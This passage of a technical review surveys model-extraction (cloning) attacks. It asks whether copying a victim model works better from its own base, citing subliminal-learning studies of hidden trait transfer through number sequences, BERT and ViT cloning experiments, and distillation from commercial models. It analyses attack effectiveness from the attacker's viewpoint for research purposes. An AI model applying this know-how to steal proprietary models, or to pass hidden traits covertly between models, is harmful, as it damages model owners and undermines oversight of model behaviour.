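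Models that start from the same checkpoint can also diverge during training. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) studied how sensitive training is to its starting conditions, using measures that include the loss barrier, a rise in error along the straight line between two models' weights. Pairs of fine-tuned BERT models with a higher loss barrier also tended to differ more in their internal representations. This fits the earlier finding that even the victim's owner cannot reproduce the model exactly by retraining.

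### Subliminal learning in language models

In their best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher language model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded any reply that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student had the same base as the teacher, and after fine-tuning it often said owls when asked for its favourite animal. Students with a different base mostly did not pick up the preference.

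This is a useful extreme case for cloning because the collected answers contain nothing about animals. If the student still learns the preference, the shared base is a likely reason.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes how the numbers carry the preference. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activations in one main direction. That shift slightly affects all of the teacher's output, including its numbers. A student trained on the numbers learns a similar shift because it helps the student predict them.

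In a student with the same base, the shift also represents "owls". Another model represents owls in a different direction, so the same numbers should not shift it toward owls. Blank and colleagues found that shifting a model in this way reliably improved its predictions only for text generated by the same model. Shifts taken from OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen.

Even when a student has the same base as its teacher, how much it picks up the teacher's traits depends on how it is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student trained with LoRA at rank 1, the most restrictive setting, named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. A student trained with all its weights free to change did so 3% of the time. Feng and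 colleagues suggest that restricting the update favours simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit the sequences. Many cloners use LoRA to save memory, so they may get this effect unintentionally.

It is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the preference weakened or disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. Feng and colleagues dispute that paper's conclusions about LoRA, but the finding about prompts is separate. If it applies to clones, a behaviour picked up this way might not appear when the attacker uses the clone with a different system prompt.

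### What the two models have to share

The experiments so far don't show what two models must share to count as having "the same base". Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by varying the random weights at the start of pre-training, the order and content of the training text, and the model's size and architecture. They mainly used Pythia models with 160 million parameters and OLMo models with 1 billion.

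Each teacher learned to prefer an animal and then wrote number sequences, and a student trained on those sequences. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. For those students only, it also shows how much higher the probability was than the matching control's. By chance, the share in the second column would rarely exceed 6%.

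| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
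| Same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Other pairs** | | | |
| Pythia of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Only the two "same model" rows correspond to a clone with the correct base. Every other row pairs two different pre-trained checkpoints. The same-model pairs did best in both families, by a wide margin in Pythia and a smaller one in OLMo.

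The results in the other rows are mixed. In Pythia, pairs with the same initial weights did clearly better than pairs without them, as one might expect from the gradient argument. In OLMo, sharing initial weights made no visible difference, while sharing the training text helped somewhat. The theory predicts little about either case, since pre-training had moved both models far from their initial weights before the experiment began.

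An attacker who knows only the victim's family might start from a model of another size, but on this measure that would help very little. Pythia pairs of different sizes did about as badly as Pythia-OLMo pairs, although students in both groups still beat the controls far more often than chance would explain.

Tang and colleagues also found that the published Pythia models meant to differ in their initial weights had all started from the same weights, so they trained two new models to make the comparison. Earlier studies that relied on those published models to vary the initial weights may need rechecking.

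The results contradict the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that the two models must share their initial weights. Transfer between different models was statistically significant in every row of the table, so a shared base makes transfer more likely and stronger but isn't necessary. In Pythia, however, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a cloner would want to avoid.

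Starting from the teacher's exact checkpoint was not always best. Tang and colleagues took checkpoints from several stages of Pythia-160M's pre-training and tried each as both teacher and student. Numbers generated by a teacher built on the step 85,000 checkpoint had a stronger effect on students built on later checkpoints than on a student built on the same one. Some checkpoints worked well as teachers but poorly as students. This is mildly encouraging for an attacker who has identified the right training run but not the right checkpoint.

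### When the answers reveal the trait directly

In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues gave students the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. Each student wrote ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. Preferences now passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs tested, and students with the teacher's own base had no consistent advantage. In 13 of the 30 pairs, a teacher with a different base had a stronger effect than one with the student's own base.

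A likely reason is that the probabilities covered animal names. The text never mentioned the animal, but a teacher that favors bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, and a student with any base can learn from that. To test this, Tang and colleagues ran a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, with animal names removed. Transfer almost vanished from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. It fell sharply between models with the same base, but some remained.

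Something similar may happen with ordinary text. Feng and colleagues discuss experiments in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answers everyday requests, and filters remove any answer that mentions the preference. The preference can still pass to unrelated models, and later work found subtle traces of it that human readers could often identify.

This suggests that starting from the correct base should help most with behaviour that the collected answers barely reveal. When the answers show a behaviour openly, a capable clone should be able to learn it from any base. An attacker who wants a cheap medical assistant and can ask thousands of medical questions may therefore gain little from knowing the base. An attacker looking for the victim's unusual mistakes should gain more, since few of the collected answers will contain them. None of these experiments tested that prediction on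 an actual clone.

### Passing on a preference and agreeing overall

Subliminal learning also achieves less than the original argument implied. A student that picks up one of its teacher's preferences may still disagree with the teacher on most other subjects, and the preference it picks up may not quite match the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourite colours, animals and cities, then measured how the preferences of students with the same base changed across all the possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. If the teacher favoured emerald, for example, the student could shift more towards green than towards emerald.

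Such a student would still disagree with its teacher, because emerald and green count as different answers under the definition of agreement used for clones. But the answers that became more likely tended to be closely related to the teacher's favourite. An exact-match test would miss that similarity, and a test of only whether the student moved in the right general direction would overstate how good a copy it was.

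The victim's answers can contain more about the victim than a standard clone learns from them, even when the clone starts from the correct base. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and searched for the system prompt that best explained a set of number sequences. In 18 of 20 attempts, the prompt they found named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also worked on some data from which ordinary students had failed to learn the preference. Those students did learn it when the team changed the training, for example by adding extra tokens to the student's system prompt or by adjusting only the table that turns tokens into vectors.

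## Experiments that change the clone's starting model

If the gradient argument carries over to real attacks, a clone trained from the victim's own base should agree with the victim more often than a clone trained from another model on the same answers. This is hard to test because two base models nearly always differ in other ways that can change a clone's score. One may be larger, may split text into different tokens, or may be stronger, meaning that it would do better at the task whatever answers it learned from.

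A crossed design controls for the difference in general strength between two bases. The researcher fine-tunes one victim from base A and another from base B, then clones each victim from both bases. This produces two clones that start from their victim's base and two that don't. Each group has one clone from A and one from B, so comparing the groups cancels out the difference in strength.

### Two sizes of BERT

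Krishna and colleagues ran this design with BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and BERT-base, which has 12. The two models share a tokenizer and pre-training text, but Google pre-trained them separately, so they share no weights. The scores below are for clones trained on Wikipedia-based queries.

| Victim's base | Clone's base | MNLI (accuracy, %) | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8 | 86.1 |
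| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3 | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7 | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5 | 81.2 |

The effect of strength is the average score of the BERT-large clones minus the average of the BERT-base clones. The effect of match is the average of the two matched pairs minus the average of the two mismatched ones:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{MNLI, strength:}\quad & \tfrac{77.8+76.3}{2}-\tfrac{75.7+72.5}{2}=77.05-74.10=2.95\\
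\text{MNLI, match:}\quad & \tfrac{77.8+75.7}{2}-\tfrac{76.3+72.5}{2}=76.75-74.40=2.35\\
\text{SQuAD, strength:}\quad & \tfrac{86.1+84.2}{2}-\tfrac{83.0+81.2}{2}=85.15-82.10=3.05\\
\text{SQuAD, match:}\quad & \tfrac{86.1+83.0}{2}-\tfrac{84.2+81.2}{2}=84.55-82.70=1.85
\end{aligned}$$

On both tasks, starting the clone from a stronger model helped somewhat more than matching the victim's base, but matching also helped. When the victim came from BERT-large, a BERT-large clone had both advantages and beat a BERT-base clone by 5.3 points on MNLI and 4.9 F1 on SQuAD. When the victim came from BERT-base, the BERT-large clone had only the advantage of strength, but it still won by 0.6 points and 1.2 F1. An attacker who knew that the victim's base was BERT-base would therefore have done slightly better by starting from BERT-large anyway. However, there is only one score for each pair of victim and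 clone, so a gap of 0.6 could be chance.

The match effect also has two possible explanations. BERT-base clones did worse when copying a BERT-large victim (72.5%) than when copying a BERT-base one (75.7%). This may be because they lacked the right starting weights, or because a small model has trouble imitating a larger one, whatever weights either started from. The experiment can't separate these explanations because its two bases differed in size, so the clone and victim shared a checkpoint whenever they were the same size. Using two bases of equal size would have avoided the problem.

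### A different model family, and no pre-training at all

Krishna and colleagues also cloned a BERT-large victim starting from XLNet-large, a stronger pre-trained model with a different tokenizer and training method. On SQuAD, with Wikipedia-based queries, the XLNet clone scored 89.2 F1 and the BERT-large clone 86.1.

They also trained both models on SQuAD's original human answers, which provides a control for the models' difference in strength. XLNet led by 2.2 F1 there (92.8 against 90.6). If starting from the wrong base hurt the clone, this lead should have shrunk when both models learned from a BERT-large victim. It grew to 3.1 on Wikipedia-based queries but shrank to 1.8 on nonsense queries (80.9 against 79.1). The task scores therefore show no clear sign of a penalty for using a base from outside the victim's model family.

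Starting without a pre-trained base lowered the clone's score far more. The team trained QANet, a question-answering network with 1.3 million parameters that start as random numbers, on the same BERT-large victim's answers. Trained on real SQuAD questions, it reached 79.5 F1, so it was big enough to learn the task reasonably well. Trained on Wikipedia-based queries, it reached only 58.9, or 54.0 without GloVe, a public set of pre-trained word vectors. BERT-large lost just 4.5 F1 between training on the real data and training on those queries, while QANet lost about 20. A pre-trained model has already learned a good deal about language, and odd queries seem to be enough to teach it the task. A network without pre-training has to learn language from the queries as well.

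Krishna and colleagues conclude from these results that attackers can maximise their accuracy by fine-tuning more powerful models, and that matching architectures is "a secondary concern". This is fair for an attacker who wants a cheap substitute, but it is based entirely on task scores. They report agreement between victim and clone only where both started from BERT-large, so their results provide little evidence about whether matching architectures matters to an attacker who wants to reproduce the victim's mistakes.

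The missing agreement figures can't be worked out from the task scores either. On MNLI, the BERT-large victim answered 85.8% of questions correctly and the clone built on BERT-base answered 72.5% correctly, so the two could have agreed on anywhere from 58.3% to 86.7% of questions. The matched clone agreed with the victim on 82.2%, so the mismatched clone could have agreed with it much less often than the matched clone did, or slightly more often.

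### Image classifiers with another backbone

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *StolenLoRA*, where they cloned image classifiers. The victims' base model, called a backbone in this field, was ViT-Base, a vision transformer that is roughly the counterpart of BERT for images. Its developers had trained it on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled pictures, and Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it with LoRA on five narrower tasks.

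Wang and colleagues' attack needs only the names of the victim's categories. A language model writes picture descriptions for each category, and an image generator turns them into pictures. In the version called DSL, the clone first classifies each picture. If it confidently chooses the category the picture was meant to show, the attacker trains it on that category without querying the victim. The attacker queries the victim about the pictures for which the clone chooses a different category or is least confident. Wang and colleagues compared their attack with KnockoffNets, an older attack, which in this comparison drew its queries from 3 million general web images. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 10,000 queries.

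| Task | Victim | DSL, same backbone | DSL, other backbone | KnockoffNets, same backbone | KnockoffNets, other backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species (CUBS200) | 88.1 | 73.2 | 50.1 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech256) | 94.5 | 89.3 | 65.0 | 85.7 | 41.3 |
| 67 indoor scenes (Indoor67) | 85.5 | 82.6 | 65.1 | 79.2 | 41.8 |
| 101 dishes (Food101) | 91.1 | 80.6 | 44.5 | 82.5 | 14.5 |
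| 102 flowers (Flowers102) | 98.7 | 87.5 | 61.2 | 76.2 | 14.2 |

On average, changing the backbone cost DSL 25 points and KnockoffNets 55. The match effects in the BERT experiment were about 2.

The other backbone was also a ViT-Base, so its architecture and size were the same. Its developers had trained it on ImageNet-1k as a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, without using labels. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) lists 14 million images for ImageNet-21k and 1.2 million for ImageNet-1k, so the second backbone was trained on less than a tenth as many images.

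The mismatched backbone was probably weaker at these tasks, which would account for some of the loss. Wang and colleagues don't report how well it does when trained on the real labelled pictures, a control that Krishna and colleagues included for XLNet. They also used the same learning rate and number of passes for both backbones, and those settings may have suited one better than the other. Every victim had the same backbone, so they couldn't make the crossed comparison either. The experiment separates the effect of matching the victim's backbone from the effects of size and architecture, but not from the effect of the backbone's strength.

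The choice of pictures mattered too. On birds, the second backbone reached 50.1% with pictures made for the task and 6.8% with general web images, so the low score can't be mainly because it was unable to tell birds apart. Wang and colleagues also used a better language model to write the descriptions, in the simpler version of their attack that sends every picture to the victim. On birds and indoor scenes, this added about 1 point with the same backbone and 3.5 to 4.4 points with the other. An attacker with the wrong base may be able to make up some of the difference with better questions.

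Replacing the victim's probabilities with bare labels had a more puzzling effect. When the clone had the same backbone as the victim, the simpler attack's accuracy on birds fell from 75.4% to 67.0%. With the other backbone, accuracy sometimes fell and sometimes rose, as on Caltech256, where it went from 51.8% to 56.7%. Perhaps a clone can make better use of detailed probabilities when it shares the victim's backbone. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that bare labels kept the clone with the other backbone from fitting the artificial pictures too closely.

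StolenLoRA's abstract gives an attack success rate of up to 96.60%, "even in cross-backbone scenarios", which is easy to misread. The 96.60% comes from indoor scenes, with the clone and victim sharing a backbone. The highest rate when their backbones differed was 76.09%. The success rate is the clone's accuracy divided by the victim's ($82.61/85.52 = 0.966$), so it doesn't measure how often the two models agree.

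Wang and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring fidelity. They started a clone from the other backbone, trained it on the victim's own training pictures to make the copy as close as possible, and compared the two models' predicted probabilities. These were closer to each other on held-out pictures from the task than on general web images. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the backbones, which is plausible, but they did not train a same-backbone clone for comparison. Clones with the correct base also diverge from their victims on unfamiliar input, as Krishna and colleagues' SQuAD clone did.

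### Accuracy and agreement can favour different bases

Raj and Varma measured both accuracy and agreement for clones that started from the correct base and from a wrong one. They built victims from seven backbones, three of them vision transformers (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L, from smallest to largest) and four of them ResNets, an older and weaker design. The owner and the attacker each trained only the last layer. The attacker sent 5,000 general ImageNet pictures and received only labels.

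In one set of results, the attacker always starts from ViT-L, the strongest backbone. In another, the attacker starts from the victim's own backbone. Raj and Varma don't compare the two sets, but most of the victims are the same, so the comparison is straightforward. Here are the results for three of the backbones, in per cent.

| Victim's backbone and task | Accuracy, ViT-L clone | Accuracy, own-backbone clone | Agreement, ViT-L clone | Agreement, own-backbone clone |
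|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| ViT-S, Indoor-67 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 49.7 | 58.7 |
| ViT-S, Caltech-256 | 58.2 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 61.2 |
| ViT-B, Indoor-67 | 46.6 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 51.5 |
| ViT-B, Caltech-256 | 57.9 | 63.2 | 54.7 | 61.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 88.9 | 72.1 | 77.9 | 72.4 |
| ResNet-34, Indoor-67 | 39.7 | 31.3 | 39.6 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-34, Caltech-256 | 54.9 | 37.2 | 52.4 | 44.9 |

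(CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object. The table omits the ViT-B victim for that task because its accuracy is 94.1% in one set of results and 86.9% in the other, so the two can't be the same model.)

The ResNet-34 victim for indoor scenes is the clearest example. A clone that started from ResNet-34 was 8.4 points less accurate than one that started from ViT-L, but it agreed with the victim 5.6 points more often. ResNet-34 was therefore the better starting model for an attacker who wanted to predict this victim's answers, even though ViT-L produced a better scene classifier.

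In the 17 usable comparisons across all backbones, the clone built from the victim's own backbone was more accurate than the ViT-L clone in five and agreed with the victim more often in nine. In all 17, it compared better with the ViT-L clone on agreement than on accuracy. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because a weaker clone loses no agreement, and may gain some, when it gets a question wrong that the victim also got wrong. This could explain much of the ResNet results. It explains the ViT-S and ViT-B results less well, because there the own-backbone clone beat the ViT-L clone on both measures, and by more on agreement.

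Some of these gaps are small enough to be noise. Both sets of results include a ViT-L victim paired with a ViT-L clone, and the agreement for that pairing differs by 0.4 to 2.0 points between the two sets. The ViT-S gains of 9.0 and 7.0 points on the two harder tasks are well above that range, but the 2.3-point gain on CIFAR-10 is barely above it.

ViT-S's smaller size might explain its result. Strength can't, because ViT-L was the stronger backbone and still did worse. ViT-S represents each image with fewer numbers than ViT-L does, so its last layer has fewer weights to fit, which helps when the attacker has only a few thousand labels. Cloning a ViT-B victim from ViT-S would have tested this, but ViT-S was the starting point only for ViT-S victims. These image models have no tokenizer in the usual sense, so tokenizer differences aren't a concern.

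These victims are also the most favourable case for a matching backbone, since the owner left the backbone unchanged. Raj and Varma also attacked victims whose every layer had been fine-tuned, using four starting models that included two of the victims' own backbones, ResNet-34 and ViT-B. For both kinds of victim, they report that a ResNet-34 clone agreed with smaller victims about as often as the vision-transformer clones did, or more often, mainly on the two harder tasks. It agreed with larger victims less often than those clones did. The pattern held for small victims in general, not just those built on ResNet-34, so similar capacity could explain it as well as a shared backbone could. The attacker also trained only the last layer of the ViT-B clone, so the clone couldn't reproduce the changes that full fine-tuning had made to the victim's backbone.

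### The missing experiment on language models

The equivalent experiment on language models would fine-tune a victim from each of two bases of similar size and strength, say Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, clone each victim from each base, and measure agreement as well as task score. A search of work published between 2024 and 2026 found no such experiment, and none that cloned even a single fine-tuned language model from both its correct base and a wrong one and reported both measures.

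Liu and colleagues report both measures for many attacks, but they never vary the clone's base for a given victim. They use one Llama pair and one Qwen pair, and each clone starts from a smaller model in the victim's family. They could test the effect of the clone's base with little change to their benchmark, by swapping the two starting models.

There is one direct comparison of correct and wrong bases, in a related attack that recovers fine-tuning data. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* uses a base model as a reference for what the victim was like before fine-tuning. For a victim built on LLaMA2-7B, the recovered text's overlap with the real data, measured by BLEU, was 0.465 with the correct base, 0.463 with Gemma-7B and 0.455 with ChatGLM3-6B. A method that used no base model reached 0.438. For that purpose, almost any decent base would do. However,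 this attack uses the base as a reference, whereas cloning uses it as a starting point for training, so the result applies only loosely to cloning.

### Which teachers suit which students

At least one language model in research on ordinary distillation was trained on the answers of its own fine-tuned version. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small base models on the answers. They scored each resulting student model on two tests in which a GPT-4 model judges whether the student's reply is better than a reference reply.

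Gemma-2-2B did best when it learned from Gemma-2-2b-it, Google's instruction-tuned version of the same checkpoint. It learned less from Gemma-2-9b-it and Gemma-2-27b-it, although both are larger and more capable. Xu and colleagues call pairing a base model with its own tuned version "not practically applicable", since a developer who had the tuned version would not need to recreate it. The pairing is relevant to a cloner, who has access to the tuned version's answers but not its weights.

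The tokenizer can't explain why the smallest teacher won, because all the Gemma 2 models share one, and the teacher's strength can't explain it either. Size is harder to rule out, because Gemma-2-2b-it was the same size as its student as well as descended from it. In several model families, Xu and colleagues found that medium-sized teachers gave better results than the largest ones, and they suggest that small students struggle to learn from answers too far beyond their ability. The scores are win rates, so they don't show whether this student also behaved most like its teacher.

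Teachers from the same family often helped too, but not always. One student was a 4-billion-parameter model that Nvidia made by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B. It averaged 8.9% on the two tests after learning from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 16.2% after learning from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. GPT-4's answers gave the worst result in that comparison, 5.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the answers being shorter than the judge preferred.

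Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, found something similar in mathematics. They trained LLaMA-1B students on solutions to school maths problems from 15 teacher models, then tested them on new problems. LLaMA-1B learned more from a Qwen teacher than from any Llama teacher. The student of the most accurate teacher, LLaMA-70B Instruct, scored 44.5%, 7.7 points below the best student. Across all the teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its student's score was only 0.11.

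They propose a score, GRACE, that predicts which teacher will suit a student before any training. The student reads a small sample of the teacher's answers, and for each answer the program computes the gradient, meaning the direction and size of the change that training on it would make to the student's weights. It divides the sample into $C$ parts and calculates

$$\text{GRACE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\hat\Sigma_{-i}^{-1}\,\Sigma_i\big)$$

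Here $\Sigma_i$ records how large the gradients in part $i$ are in each direction, and $\hat\Sigma_{-i}$ records which directions the gradients in the other parts cover. A low score is good because it means that the student needs only modest changes to fit the answers, and that no answer pulls it in a direction the rest of the sample doesn't. For LLaMA-1B, GRACE had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the student's final accuracy. Choosing a teacher by GRACE gave a student within 0.3 points of the best.

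The student's ordinary loss on the teacher's answers was a much worse guide, with a correlation of 0.44. Loss is the simplest way to measure how well a base fits a victim, and Xu and colleagues build their measure of compatibility on it. The maths results suggest that an attacker who compared several candidate bases and picked the one with the lowest loss on the stored answers would often choose badly, at least if the aim is a high task score.

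GRACE ranks teachers for a fixed student, but an attacker has a fixed teacher, the victim, and must choose among students. The score may not work for that choice, because gradients from models of different sizes and designs aren't obviously comparable. Panigrahi and colleagues don't use it to compare students.

The style of a teacher's answers also mattered, sometimes more than whether the teacher and student came from the same model family. Gemma 2 models were among the best teachers in Xu and colleagues' chat experiment but among the worse ones in Panigrahi and colleagues' maths experiment, where they gave extremely concise solutions. So when a teacher from the student's own family does well or badly, its writing style may be the reason.

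### Imitating a teacher's probabilities

Several experiments from 2026 use on-policy distillation to compare students that share a base or family with their teacher and students that don't. The student writes an answer, the teacher supplies its probability for each token, and the student learns to match those probabilities. Most commercial APIs would not allow this, but the results are evidence about how much a shared base makes two models more similar.

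*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) includes a true correct-base pair, in which the teacher was made by further training the student's own base with reinforcement learning. It also tests a teacher from a different model family. With the same-base teacher, the student's tokens stayed within the teacher's high-probability range throughout training. With the other teacher, the student often wrote tokens to which the teacher gave low probability, and the mismatch was wider at every step examined.

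The result is less surprising than it looks because reinforcement learning usually changes a model's weights very little, so the first teacher and the student were nearly the same model before distillation began. A victim with heavy supervised training would start out much further from the student. The two teachers also differed in more than their base, including their tokenizers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights.

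*CompassOPD* (2026) used Qwen3-4B as the student and two models from the newer Qwen3.5 family, with 4 and 35 billion parameters, as teachers. The larger teacher performed far better than the smaller one, yet the students trained from them scored only 0.1 points apart. A mismatch between teacher and student can apparently erase most of a stronger teacher's advantage. The two families come from the same company and are one generation apart, so an attacker who knows only that the victim is "a Qwen model" could face the same problem.

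*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that directly imitating the probabilities of a teacher from another family improved a 1.5-billion-parameter student, but by less than reinforcement learning without a teacher. The paper suggests this is because the two models reason differently. These results again concern task scores. Also, an attacker who collects only text trains the student on the teacher's answers instead of the student's own, which may reduce the problem or change it altogether.

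### How good a clone from the wrong base can be

When the victim's base model is private, an attacker has to start from a different model, and the choice affects how well the clone matches the victim. Liang and colleagues used their LoRD attack to copy GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, starting from five public models: Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters), OPT (6.7 billion), Qwen-2 (7 billion), Mistral-V3 (7 billion) and Llama-3 (8 billion). OPT, the oldest, gave noticeably lower fidelity than the rest. Phi-3 came close to Llama-3's fidelity with less than half the parameters.

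They conclude that the starting model's own ability affects the result and that its size hardly matters above about 2.7 billion parameters. The first conclusion fits Krishna and colleagues' findings. The second is less certain, because size mattered in another of Liang and colleagues' experiments. They trained OPT models of seven sizes, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, to copy how GPT models translate, and the German-to-English clones kept improving as size increased. For Russian to English, even the 30-billion-parameter clone did worse than a 1.3-billion-parameter clone did for German. Liang and colleagues think a base needs some prior knowledge of the task, such as knowledge of Russian from its training text, before it can learn from the victim.

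Phi-3's good result may have another cause. Phi-3-mini tends to call itself GPT-4, which suggests that it had already learned something from models related to the victims before the attack began. As far as anyone knows, none of the five bases shares weights with a GPT model, so the experiment compares the strength of wrong bases and doesn't test how well a correct one would do.

On a narrow task, a clone built on the wrong base may do so well that the correct base could improve it very little. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes replacing a working agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano to approve or reject cases. The replacement, Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the agent's past decisions, agreed with 91.3% of the agent's held-out decisions. The agent agreed with itself less often when it saw the same cases again. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was also the most accurate model when judged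 against labels from people who didn't know which model had made each decision. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had failed to return a usable decision in 23% of cases.

This is one of the few language-model results that report both agreement and a task score, and the clone did well on both from an unrelated base. But the task involved a choice between two main outcomes, and there were plenty of recorded examples. It would be harder for a clone to agree with the teacher as often as the teacher agrees with itself where the answers are long or the interesting behaviour is rare.

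Any future comparison will also need to test the starting model before the attack and subtract its existing similarity to the victim, because related models can already behave alike. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compared how AI agents use tools and found that pairs from the same developer's family scored 5.9 percentage points higher on a similarity measure than pairs from different families. In a separate experiment, training a model on Claude's behaviour raised its similarity to Claude on the same measure from 0.59 to 0.72. The family difference was therefore nearly half as large as the increase from training.

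## Copying a commercial model whose base is secret

An attacker who wants to copy Claude, GPT or Gemini has to start from a different base model, because the owners keep the original private. The attacker chooses among models whose weights are available, based on how strong each one is and how well it learns from the victim's answers.

The aim usually changes too. A company that already has its own language model wants it to write better code or solve harder problems, and has little use for another model's particular mistakes.

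### The 2023 case against imitation

Early in 2023, several teams reported that they had nearly matched ChatGPT by fine-tuning small open models on its answers. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such copying worked. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

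About 70 crowd workers compared the clones' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which, and rated about 70% of the clones' answers as equal or better. But on tests of academic subjects, factual questions and programming, the clones did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers barely improved these scores, while starting from a larger base improved them steadily.

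Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the clones had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. In one of their examples, ChatGPT and a clone answered a technical question about two machine-learning methods. Both answers opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, all in an equally confident tone. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the clone's was wrong throughout. A reader without the relevant expertise could easily have taken the clone for a faithful copy.

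Copying a single skill went much better. Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT to write about 6,000 questions and answers on facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. Training LLaMA on these greatly improved its accuracy on a test of similar questions, bringing it close to ChatGPT's. The 6,000 examples can't have contained most of the facts in the test, so the training probably made LLaMA better at using facts it had already learned in pre-training.

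The experiment is good evidence that a better base helps, but weaker evidence about why. Gudibande and colleagues used size as a stand-in for quality, and GPT-2 and LLaMA also differ in their pre-training data. They did not rule out that a far larger and more varied set of answers, perhaps one approaching the scale of pre-training, would be enough to copy the model.

### What reasoning adds

Since then, developers have trained students on reasoning traces as well as final answers. A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, so it includes the intermediate steps that a final answer such as "42" leaves out, and the student can learn to imitate them.

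*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the difference with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and traces from three commercial models. MATH is a harder set of problems than GSM8K, the school maths test. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| What the student learned from | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
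| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

On the school problems, the traces added about 50 points, with little difference between traces from different companies' models. On the harder problems, they added between 1 and 5 points over final answers alone. The near-zero scores before training suggest that the base often failed to produce an answer in the expected form, so part of the 50-point gain may come from the student learning how to set out a solution. A base of this size may be too weak for the harder problems, which would fit the 2023 findings.

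Reasoning traces also helped a student that carries out tasks on websites. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the student completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a test built on simulated websites, after training on the teacher's actions and reasoning. Without the reasoning, it completed 33.6%. Cutting off each passage of reasoning at 500 characters lowered the score further, to 31.0%, perhaps because the student learned to stop partway through its reasoning.

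In the same experiment, letting the teacher think for longer produced a worse student, at 24.4%. The paper's explanation is that the teacher did more of its reasoning out of sight and included less of it in its visible output. If so, a stronger commercial model can be a worse teacher when its visible output omits its reasoning.

Training on a teacher's outputs can improve a student's answers while making its reasoning worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined students trained on a teacher's step-by-step answers to medical questions, using another model to judge the individual steps. Qwen3-8B got more questions right after training, but its steps got worse. Llama-3.1-8B's steps also got worse, and larger Qwen models showed the same effect to a lesser degree. Mistral-7B, which started out weaker, improved in both its answers and its steps. The training may disrupt sound reasoning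 that a strong base already has, although Mistral's reasoning was harder to judge because its layout was less regular.

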